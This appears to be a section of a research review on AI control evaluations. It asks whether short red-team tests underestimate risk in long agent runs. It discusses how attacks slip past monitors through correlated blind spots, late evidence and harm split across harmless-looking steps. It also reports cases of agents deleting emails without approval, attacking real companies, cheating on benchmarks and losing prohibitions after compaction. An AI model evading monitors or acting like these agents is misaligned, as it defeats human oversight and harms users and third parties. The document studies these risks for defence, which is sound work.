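The observed rates rose much less than predicted. One likely reason is that many episodes ended before the limit, since an episode stops when the agent gives a final answer. Raising the limit doesn't lengthen an episode that would have ended after three turns anyway. Assuming every episode under the lower limit used all 4 turns, a constant hazard would fit the results if episodes under the higher limit lasted the equivalent of about 6.5 turns for long-horizon instability and about 4.7 turns for the 14 other categories. Early endings could therefore explain most of the gap without any change in the hazard.

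Differences between models probably contributed too. The comparison included both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, which behaved unsafely in 0.9 percent and 65.6 percent of episodes, respectively, in another part of the study. The more vulnerable models tend to fail early, so in pooled results the episodes that are still safe after 4 turns come mostly from models that would rarely fail within 10 turns.

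Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe episodes from the main tests and found that in 93 of them (55 percent) the agent first overstepped in the first two turns. If about 47 percent of all episodes are unsafe, as in the main tests, a constant hazard would put about 58 percent of the failures in the first two of four turns. The timing of the failures is therefore no evidence that the hazard was already falling within the first four turns.

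Chance also affects the comparison, because the 10-turn episodes were new runs, not continuations. The reported significance tests imply that 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe under the higher limit and 6 went from unsafe to safe. Extra turns can't undo an unsafe act, so those 6 reflect variation between runs or in the judging. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 78 percent of labels. The net rise of 5 unsafe scenarios out of 110 in the other categories is therefore weak evidence of any effect. In the long-horizon instability category, all 6 scenarios that changed went from safe to unsafe.

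Assuming a constant hazard therefore overstated the risk in these episodes, and the 63 percent figure could be too high for a similar reason. But the comparison only covers a change from 4 turns to 10, and the clearest rise was in the one category defined by errors that accumulate.

### How length can help the defender

A longer attack gives a monitor more chances to catch it. Suppose an attack needs 50 visible steps, and the monitor has a 5 percent chance of catching each one. If the catches are independent, the attack escapes detection with probability 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, so the monitor would stop more than nine such attacks in ten.

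Now suppose the catches are perfectly correlated, so that the monitor either recognises a given attack at every step or misses it at every step. The average catch rate per step is still 5 percent, but 95 percent of attacks escape. In a less extreme case, the monitor has a 10 percent chance per step of catching an attack for half of all attacks, and never catches the rest. The average is again 5 percent, and about half of all attacks escape.

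Multiplying per-step catch rates can therefore make a safety estimate far too favourable. Some correlation between steps is likely, because the same monitor reads every step with the same blind spots. Testers can avoid the problem by scoring whole attacks instead of single steps, if the test attacks are as long as the ones they are worried about.

Correlation can help an attacker in another way. Suppose an attack has two stages that each succeed 10 percent of the time. The chance that both succeed is 1 percent if the stages are independent, but 10 percent if one hidden condition decides both. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example to show why average success rates for separate stages are not enough to bound the risk of the whole task.

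Long runs also produce more false alarms for the defender. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless step in a thousand will raise about five false alarms in a run of 5,000 steps. If people can review only one alarm per run, the testers have to make the monitor less sensitive, which lowers its chance of catching each step of a real attack.

### Whether short tests are already pessimistic

The best defence of short tests is that they involve much worse behaviour than is likely in deployment. The red team attacks in every episode, while a deployed agent may never attack. If only one run in a thousand involved an attempt at harm, the risk per run could not exceed 0.1 percent, even if every attempt succeeded. On this view, assuming an attack in every episode leaves a wide enough margin to cover whatever the tests miss by being short.

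Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, make similarly pessimistic assumptions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats every error by an AI system as if a maximally competent adversary had chosen it. Its bound on total harm still includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of steps. The argument works because, in its setting, a few bad actions aren't enough to cause serious harm. If one action in a thousand is bad and sabotage takes ten bad actions, a run of 100 actions is very unlikely to include enough of them, while a run of 10,000 would include ten on average.

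*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) instead limits its claim to the month ahead. It argues that tests of the safeguards give a conservative bound on the risk during that period, and it relies on the developer to correct the deployment within the month if the risk increases.

The defence is flawed because assuming an attack accounts only for the agent's willingness to cause harm. A longer run can't make the agent more willing than the test already assumes, but it can make an attack more likely to succeed. The agent may meet an opportunity that no short episode contained, or become more capable by learning about its surroundings. In the example of the agent that waits, its willingness stays the same, but its chance of success rises from 1 percent to as much as 63 percent.

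The total risk of a long run may still be low if real agents are very rarely willing to cause harm. But this is an assumption about the agent's intentions, and control evaluations are meant to work without such assumptions. A company that relies on it to offset the added risk of longer runs needs separate evidence, because a test in which the red team always attacks doesn't measure how often a real agent would attack.

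## How an agent becomes more capable during a run

An agent may become more capable during a run even though its model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to text, stay the same. It can learn from feedback, try again after failing, build up tools, notes and knowledge of its surroundings, and carry out plans whose early steps help only later. A red team in a short episode has less time to do this, so it may be weaker than a deployed agent that uses the same model.

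### Learning from feedback

In-context learning is when an agent improves by using information in its context, without any change to its weights. The information may be an error message, a failed test or a colleague's reply. For example, an agent that reads "permission denied" learns that one approach is blocked, and often why.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the simplest kind of feedback helps. They tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and could submit up to 999 answers. In five of each model's runs per task, the software reported whether each answer was correct (or, on a medical benchmark, gave its score). In another five, it confirmed only that the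 answer was saved. The researchers scored each run by its best answer.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The models got about 24 percent right with their first answers. Further answers raised this to about 33 percent without feedback and 50 percent with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software, further answers added 12.7 percentage points without feedback and 16.0 with it. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

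A verdict of "wrong" contains very little information, and it doesn't seem to have made the models' next answers much better. On both benchmarks where feedback helped, successful runs with feedback took slightly more answers than successful runs without it. The verdict probably helped mainly by keeping the models searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer. An agent should learn more from an error message that gives the cause of a failure, but the experiment did not include one.

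An agent can learn this way only while it gets feedback. An agent trying to open a locked file finds out immediately whether it succeeded, but one that plants a subtle error in a financial report may never find out whether anyone believed it, so it learns less from a longer run. Compaction can also erase a lesson if the summary leaves it out.

### Repeated attempts

An agent that learns nothing can still succeed by trying often enough. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 18 percent after 10 attempts (1 − 0.98^10) and 87 percent after 100.

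This calculation assumes that the chance is the same on every attempt and that the attempts are independent. These assumptions matter much more at 100 attempts than at 10. The table compares this calculation with three alternatives.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 2% at first, rising by 0.05 points per attempt | 20% | 99% |
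| 4% in half of all runs, zero in the other half | 17% | 49% |
| Zero for 30 attempts, then 5% | 0% | 97% |

Suppose testers carry out 300 runs and stop each one after 10 attempts. They should expect about 55 successful runs if the chance of success per attempt is constant, 60 if the agent learns slowly, and 50 if the agent cannot succeed in half the runs. Random variation typically moves such a count by about seven in either direction, so the test can't reliably tell these cases apart, even though the risk that the agent succeeds within 100 attempts ranges from 49 to 99 percent across them.

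The agent that needs 30 attempts to work out its surroundings is the worst case for the testers. They would see all 3,000 attempts fail. If they assumed a constant chance of success on each attempt, they would conclude with 95 percent confidence that the risk over 100 attempts was below about 9.5 percent, when it was actually 97 percent. More runs of the same length would only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

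Real results on fixed questions most resemble the case where some runs have no chance of success. On Humanity's Last Exam with feedback, 13 independent attempts, each with a 24 percent chance of success, would have solved about 97 percent of the questions. The models had solved only about 47 percent after 13 attempts, because some questions were beyond them and because the software ended a run after three equivalent answers in a row. McFadyen and colleagues found that, without feedback, 92 to 100 percent of runs on three of the benchmarks ended this way before the tokens ran out.

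A model may also stop while it still has untried approaches, which is why the persistence of OpenAI's internal model mattered. If a failed attempt alerts a monitor, the agent may not get another try.

### Tools, notes and knowledge of the surroundings

A long run gives an agent time for work that makes its later attempts faster. Suppose it has 1,000 steps and each attempt at a task takes 50, so it can make 20 attempts. If it uses the first 200 steps to write a script that cuts each attempt to 10 steps, it can make 80. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the script raises the agent's chance of succeeding at least once from 33 to 80 percent.

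The script is worth writing only in runs of more than 250 steps. In a 200-step episode, an agent that wrote the script would have no time to use it, so a sensible red team would make four ordinary attempts instead, with a combined 8 percent chance of success. Treating the full run as five such episodes gives a risk of 33 percent, well short of 80 percent. The red team made no mistake, since it chose the best strategy for the short episode, but that strategy is a poor one for the long run.

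An agent also becomes more capable by taking notes and gaining knowledge. Once it has learned which machines hold which data, or how a company's approval process works, it does not need to learn this again. In the AISI incident, the agent chose its target after noticing that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub. Such knowledge can outlast a run if the agent, or anyone else, stores it where a later agent can find it.

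Single cases are weak evidence of how much memory helps an agent. The second Fermat team, for example, had other advantages besides the lemmas it inherited. To isolate the effect of memory, testers could give agents a series of related tasks in random order and delete all notes and files between tasks for half of the agents. If only the agents that keep their files get better at later tasks, the files caused the improvement. In a control evaluation, the later tasks would also need to include an opportunity for harm, because notes that help with ordinary work might not help with sabotage.

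Stored knowledge can also hinder an agent. A password expires, someone reorganises the files, or the agent records a wrong conclusion and relies on it for days. An agent that has recorded a route as closed may never try it again, even after it opens.

### Plans that pay off late

Some plans produce nothing of value until nearly the end. AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, in which an agent has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the tested models could complete the range with a budget under 30 million tokens.

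Tests with budgets of up to 30 million tokens would have recorded no completed attacks, just as they would for a model that will never succeed. AISI can tell these cases apart because it also counts how many of the 32 steps an agent completes. In a control evaluation, testers could similarly give partial credit for progress towards the harmful outcome, such as gaining access that the agent has not yet used.

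Long plans can often fail even when each step is likely to succeed. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps, and any failure ends the plan, it completes the whole plan only 19 percent of the time. If it has the budget to try each step twice, and the second attempt is independent of the first, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time and the whole plan 92 percent. The extra budget makes the plan likely to succeed without making the agent more skilled at any step. It doesn't help if a failed step can't be repeated, for example because the failure locks an account.

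A set of short runs can't always replace a long one, even if it uses as many tokens in total. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On the two benchmarks made up of separate questions, the ten short runs pulled ahead early, at a combined budget of about 23,000 tokens on one and 219,000 on the other. On the three where an agent works in an environment that keeps its changes, such as a computer with files it has edited, the short runs pulled ahead only near the largest budgets tested, between 5 and 30 million tokens. Below that, the single long run did at least as well, even though the short runs had ten chances to succeed.

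At the largest budgets, splitting the budget across ten runs was better on average than using it on a single long run on all five benchmarks, but not for every model. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, three of the newer models did better with a single long run. That comparison used only 12 problems, so it is weak evidence about any one model. Across all five benchmarks, though, newer models tended to gain less from splitting their budget.

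### The same models at different token budgets

Experiments that vary the token budget measure the combined effect of these processes. To avoid separate runs for each budget, testers can run every task at the largest one, record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded, and count the tasks it would have solved within any smaller budget. This assumes that an agent starts a long run the same way as a short one. An agent that knows its budget is small might hurry or choose a simpler approach, so the method could understate what it can do with few tokens.

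AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each tested models on a selection of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run and Irregular up to 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or something similar to keep long runs going. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is usual in such tests. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

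Older models gained less from the extra tokens. They tended to level off quickly because they lost track of what they had done, recovered poorly from failures and planned badly over long stretches. A budget large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software around them. The samples were also too small for precise success rates.

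McFadyen and colleagues extended the comparison beyond hacking. The table shows the six models' average gain when the token budget rose from the highest level commonly used for each benchmark to the highest in the study. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because some budgets grew far more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
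|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench seem to have risen little, but the token budget there grew by only about a third. The rate of improvement was close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. The averages also don't show the large differences between models, especially on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

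Token budgets also affect time horizons, including the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues estimated for public models. For hacking tasks, AISI calculates a stricter horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. AISI found that this horizon rose for the best models from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours in an earlier AISI analysis. In that analysis, the newest models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, even with the smaller budget, so the tasks were too short to find where the models' reliability would begin to fall.

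Small token budgets distort time-horizon estimates because longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled human takes. A task that takes a person ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied widely. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The agent still gets a full attempt at the short ones, so its overall score can look respectable even though its results on long tasks mean very little.

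Tokens are not prohibitively expensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Three hundred of them would cost around $3,000, although a control evaluation of the same length would also require paying for monitors, human reviewers and task design.

### Where more tokens stop helping

Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. On HealthBench, where agents can't do this, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, most of the improvement came before the usual limit of 16 million tokens.

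More work can also make an answer worse. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a poorer one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored runs by the first or last answer instead of the best, success rates fell on most benchmarks. For ordinary work, the last answer is usually the one that counts. For irreversible harm, such as a leak of customer records, one successful attempt is enough, so the best attempt is the right one to score.

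An agent can also continue long after it has made a fatal error or taken an approach that won't work, as AISI describes. As the token budget grows, the average number of tokens used per success falls at first, then rises because these runs use tokens without succeeding. The rise helps show when a larger budget is no longer worthwhile for measuring ordinary ability, but it is a poor guide for safety because a rare success that takes far more tokens than average may still be the one that causes harm.

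A long record can itself weaken an agent, as Zhao's arithmetic chains and OpenAI's finding about forgotten instructions showed. An agent that loses skill is less likely to succeed at a harmful plan, but it may also forget the instruction that prohibited the plan.

### Claims that a model is not capable enough

When a model fails a test of whether it can cause a particular harm, the result shows only that it can't do so with the budget, tools, feedback and number of attempts the testers allowed. Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to deploy because it isn't capable enough to cause the harm, and their evidence is usually a failure of this kind. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

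The tests also have to be hard enough for the model to fail them. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research and development fully and reliably on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as the test results, and said that greater confidence would require more time, tests and information.

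Arguments from limited capability matter a lot in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its case on misalignment by claiming that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It also lists limitations of this case, including that the models may be better at this than the company believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

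METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their conclusion depends on tests of the models' capabilities, so it could be wrong if the company gave the same models much larger budgets than those tests did.

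The margin may also be narrow. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different part of the report and was written with access to much more of Anthropic's unpublished data. METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

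A developer can make a claim about capability more durable by reporting results at several budgets and showing that they have levelled off. The results should include partial progress, since the number of completed attacks can stay at zero even when an agent is close to succeeding. The developer can also limit each deployed run to the tested budget, but this supports the claim only if the agent starts afresh each time. Ten runs of 5 million tokens may amount to one run of 50 million if the agent can reuse tools and notes from earlier runs.

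## How an agent's behaviour changes as its context fills

As an agent's context fills, both what it can do and what it tends to do may change. Either change can lead to the same mistake. For example, an agent may delete the wrong file because it has lost track of its folders, or because it no longer follows an instruction to leave that file alone.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measures how agents' performance declines as tasks grow from 2 to 32 dependent steps. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 percent when the agent kept its whole context, and by about 50 percent when the software compressed the context. Padding the context with extra text also lowered success but did not make the decline steeper, so the number of dependent steps seems to matter more than the amount of text. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes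 a similar result from a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that collapsed, and those runs rarely recovered, but the collapses were not clearly connected to the context filling up.

Three changes in what an agent tends to do matter more for safety. The agent can follow an instruction less often even though the instruction is still in its context. It can drift towards a different goal or manner of responding. Compaction can drop or distort a constraint, so the agent no longer has the rule it was following.

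### Instructions that lose their hold

OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, but gave no figures. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gives figures for much shorter conversations. In a scripted debugging session, 12 models read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the script included a request for a long report in which the model could break any of the rules.

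Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of reports at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16, but it included the required incident number every time. Of the four models for which Gamage reports results by individual rule, three broke prohibitions more often than requirements, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost none of either. The failures correlated with the number of tokens in the context, not the number of turns.

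Many safety rules are prohibitions, so a log that only checks for required actions could miss broken prohibitions. But a ban on leaking passwords may hold up better than a ban on bullet points, which goes against a model's habits and has no support from its safety training. Mistral Large 3 was already breaking the bullet-point ban in about a quarter of reports at turn 5, so a short test would have found the problem but underestimated its size.

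*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested an even simpler rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The agent had to begin every function it wrote with a particular comment. The odds of it doing so fell by about 5.6 percent with each further function. At that rate, an agent with a 90 percent chance of adding the comment to its first function would have a 79 percent chance by its sixteenth. The actual decline was uneven and came largely in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the trend only during the analysis, and its shape varied between tasks.

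### Drift in manner

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 real sessions donated by 29 people. Most of the sessions were programming work with Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The longest had 2,484 user turns, and 42 of the sessions included at least one compaction, with 169 compactions in total.

At various points in a session, the researchers copied the context, gave the copy to a model and asked it an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same model the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched an AI assistant's usual manner. An answer that disclaimed any preference scored 3, and one that chose Python scored 0. The drift gap is the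 average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3. Four Claude models were sampled more densely in the early part of this session. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, and Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by the fifth. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but one of 0.68 after 25. Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift in 1,500 steps.

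The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions. The drift was present at the earliest checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction changed the gap by 0.03 on average, within the margin of 0.08 they had set in advance for "no change".

This is good evidence against a large, steady growth in this kind of drift, but the test's design makes growth hard to detect. At most checkpoints the model read a window of fixed size, so a later checkpoint did not mean a fuller context. When the researchers repeated the test with untruncated contexts, the gap changed by 0.01 from start to end, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.18. That interval includes changes as large as the average gap for Sonnet 5, which was about 0.17.

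The size of the gap also depends on which model scores the answers. For Sonnet 5, five judging models gave average gaps from −0.12 to +0.17, so at least one judge's scores showed no drift. The ranking of the tested models varied less between judges. Among the more recent models, Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16, and GPT-6 had a gap of almost zero.

Passages from unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the session's own history did. The drift therefore seems to be a reaction to agent work in general rather than something that builds up over a particular run. Admitting to liking Python is also far from harmful, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether agents that do so are more likely to cause harm, such as by leaking a password.

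### Drift towards another goal

Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers measured actions instead of manner. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a series of 12 programming requests. A standing instruction favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In half the experiments, comments in the code argued for the other value. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with each model.

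The comments had a large effect. Without comments, GPT-5 mini never broke an instruction to leave user records unanonymised, but it did so almost every time when comments appealed to privacy. The number of steps had a less consistent effect. When an instruction favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 0 to 100 percent by the ninth request. In the same experiment, Haiku 4.5 never broke the instruction, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in one of ten runs.

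Most of this drift was towards caution, with agents disobeying instructions to be careless with security or privacy. In one experiment, Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted towards carelessness and exported personal data without anonymising it. The study cannot show whether the number of steps or the comments caused the rise in violations, because agents that had handled more requests had also read more comments. With ten runs per experiment, observing no violations is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26 percent.

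*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated investment fund. Each agent had to maximise profit while messages from stakeholders pressed it to reduce emissions. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while seven newer models hardly did. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted and continued for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and usually took it further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal.

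In another version, the agent had to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then switch to profit. The newer models again took over from GPT-4o-mini, ten steps after the goal changed. Two of them recovered fully after the 16-step phase, but only GPT-5.1 did so after the 32-step phase. The models that failed usually invested new money correctly but neglected to sell the old shares. They may have done worse after the longer phase because of its length, or because it left them with more shares to sell.

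A drifted history made less difference in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients. Under the same kind of pressure and takeover, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Both settings gave the agent a clear choice between two goals, which real work seldom does. Still, the results fit the replays of the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 rarely stopped an attack that was already in its context.

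### Rules that compaction leaves out

In February 2026 a director of AI alignment at Meta reported that the agent OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox after she told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built an experiment around this case. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent then received a scripted request to continue.

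In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary kept the rule requiring approval in 25 sessions, and the agent broke it in 2 of those (8 percent). In the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule, the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 (37 percent). Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the total from 30 sessions to 13, so having the rule in the context helped but did not guarantee that the agent would follow it.

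*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on the same prohibited request with and without compaction. No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of episodes on average, ranging from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The average would have been 47 percent if they had never received the rule. Compaction mostly affected rules specific to an organisation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. It had little effect on rules against things that models avoid anyway, such as disclosing a social security number.

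Chen also swapped summaries between models. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. A control evaluation therefore needs to use the same summarising model as the deployment, even if the agent is the same. Chen's summaries were deliberately very short, which makes them more likely to lose the rule. Cutting the length limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88 to 23 percent.

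*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied compaction in runs long enough to need it. Agents had to rebuild existing programs and were told not to copy the original, use the internet or derive their code from someone else's. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the software's prompt for the summaries included an instruction to keep the user's constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out almost all three. Part of the rise may therefore come from a changing mix of models, if the models that compact most often also leave out the most rules.

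The lost rules did not cause the cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have caused the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to include it in its summary.

Estimates of how many constraints survive differ widely. Salle and colleagues also checked 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81 percent of them. In Wang and colleagues' test with constraints from real programming tasks, no method kept more than 28.6 percent. They tested mostly smaller open-weight models, which probably explains much of the difference. In the real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 37 percent of those about what not to do or touch.

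An agent can lose a prohibition when software compacts its conversation into a summary, and its task score may not reflect the loss. Agents can usually recover the state of their work by reading their own files, but a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. A simple remedy is to store the rules outside the text that the software compacts. When Wang and colleagues kept the rules in a separate list and added it to every summary, over 90 percent of the rules survived. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rules were in a protected system message.

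### Whether a short test would find the change

These studies disagree about when behaviour changes, partly because they measured different things over very different lengths.

| Study | What changed | When it changed | Longest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Manner of answering | Mostly within 25 steps, then level | 9,643 steps |
| McMillan | Following a simple coding rule | Largely in the first few functions | About 16 functions in a typical larger task |
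| Gamage | Obeying prohibitions | Between turns 5 and 16 in the model cited above | 25 turns |
| Saebo and colleagues | Choice between two values | Gradually in some cases, under pressure | 12 requests |
| Menon and colleagues | Pursuit of a goal | Rarely, unless the context already showed drift | 45 steps |
| Chen | Obeying organisational rules | At compaction | 4 compactions |
| Salle and colleagues | Rules present in the summary | At the first compaction, then further | About 30 compactions |

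Only Ding and colleagues followed behaviour for long enough to distinguish a plateau from slow growth, but they measured manner rather than actions. The two goal-drift studies measured actions but stopped after a few dozen steps at most, so a rise that takes hundreds of steps would not have appeared. Chen's comparison can establish that compaction causes violations, because nothing else differed between the conditions. However, its summaries were artificially short, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens in deployment.

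An episode of 50 steps will usually include the change if behaviour shifts within the first 25 steps and then stays level. If behaviour changes at compaction, an episode will include the change only if the context fills before the episode ends. The agent repairing invoices in the earlier example would reach its context limit after 130 steps, so no 50-step episode would include a compaction, however many were run.

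Testers can trigger compaction in a short test by lowering the limit at which it happens. But this could make the loss of constraints look rarer than it is. In one setting that Wang and colleagues tested, the better summarisers kept about 90 percent of constraints when they compacted 10,000 tokens, and far fewer when they compacted 100,000.

The effect of gradual context growth is the hardest to determine, and no study here determines it for harmful actions. Testers could do so by giving one model a single prohibition at the start of runs of several thousand steps each, with compaction in only half the runs. At regular intervals, they would copy the context and give the model the same opportunity to break the rule in the copy. If violations rose steadily in the runs without compaction, that would show that length alone makes the model less likely to follow the rule.

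### Why accidental drift matters to a control evaluation

A control evaluation assumes that the agent is hostile, so it may seem irrelevant that a well-meaning agent forgets a rule. Safeguards that stop an agent from deliberately deleting a mailbox should also stop one that deletes it by mistake, especially as an agent that makes a mistake has no reason to hide what it is doing.

This works only for the kinds of harm the red team tried to cause. An evaluation of leaks from a customer database doesn't test whether anything would stop the agent from deleting emails. Accidents may also be far more common than attacks. Suppose the safeguards miss 2 percent of harmful acts of either kind. If one run in a thousand includes a deliberate attempt, harm gets through in 0.002 percent of runs. If 30 percent include an accidental violation, as in the inbox experiment, harm gets through in 0.6 percent,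 or 300 times as many. Most accidents would do less damage than a planned attack, but a safety estimate that counts only attacks leaves them out.

Drift can also weaken the safeguards. The monitor is often a trusted model, which the developers consider unlikely to cause harm on purpose. On a long run, it could stop following its instructions about what to flag, in the same ways as the agent. It also reads the agent's trajectory, and Menon and colleagues found that some models drift when they are given the history of an agent that has already drifted. Their models had to continue the other agent's work, whereas a monitor only judges it, so the effect on monitors may be weaker. Testers could measure this effect by having the same monitor judge the same late actions twice, once with a fresh context and once after reading the whole run.

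Finally, drift affects testers' assumptions about honest agents. If these agents break more minor rules later in a run, the monitor will raise more alarms than it did in short episodes, and reviewers will have less time for each real attack. A company arguing that its agent would rarely attempt harm also needs evidence from both early and late in long runs.

A red-team agent can also drift from its instructions. Compaction could drop the instruction to pursue a harmful outcome, just as it could drop any other instruction. The agent would then go back to its ordinary task, and the testers would record a run in which the safeguards appeared to work.

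## How well monitors judge long runs

A monitor's catch rate is the share of harmful runs that it flags. Testers usually measure it on short runs, and it can rise or fall when the same monitor judges long ones.

In a long run, the decisive evidence may take up only a small part of the record. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one run of 2,074 actions in which Claude Opus 4.7 spent about the first 1,800 on its permitted target, then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. A monitor that read only the first 87 percent of the run would have seen no attack on an outsider.

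Harm can also come from actions that are each acceptable on their own. An agent might copy customers' addresses to a shared folder for a mailing, and later give a contractor access to that folder for a different job. Its permissions allow both actions, but together they leak the addresses. In a long run, the two actions can be hundreds of steps apart, which is farther than a short episode allows.

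The monitor is usually a language model, so a long record may not fit into its context, and reading it frequently may cost too much. The monitor's designers therefore have to decide how much of the run it reads at each check.

### How much of the run a monitor reads

The table compares the options for a run of 1,000 actions, each adding 1,200 tokens to the record. That is close to the average in ATBench-Pro, the longest of the test sets described earlier.

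| What the monitor reads | What it sees | What it loses | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action alone | A plainly harmful command, in time to block it | The background that makes an action harmful or harmless | 1.2 million |
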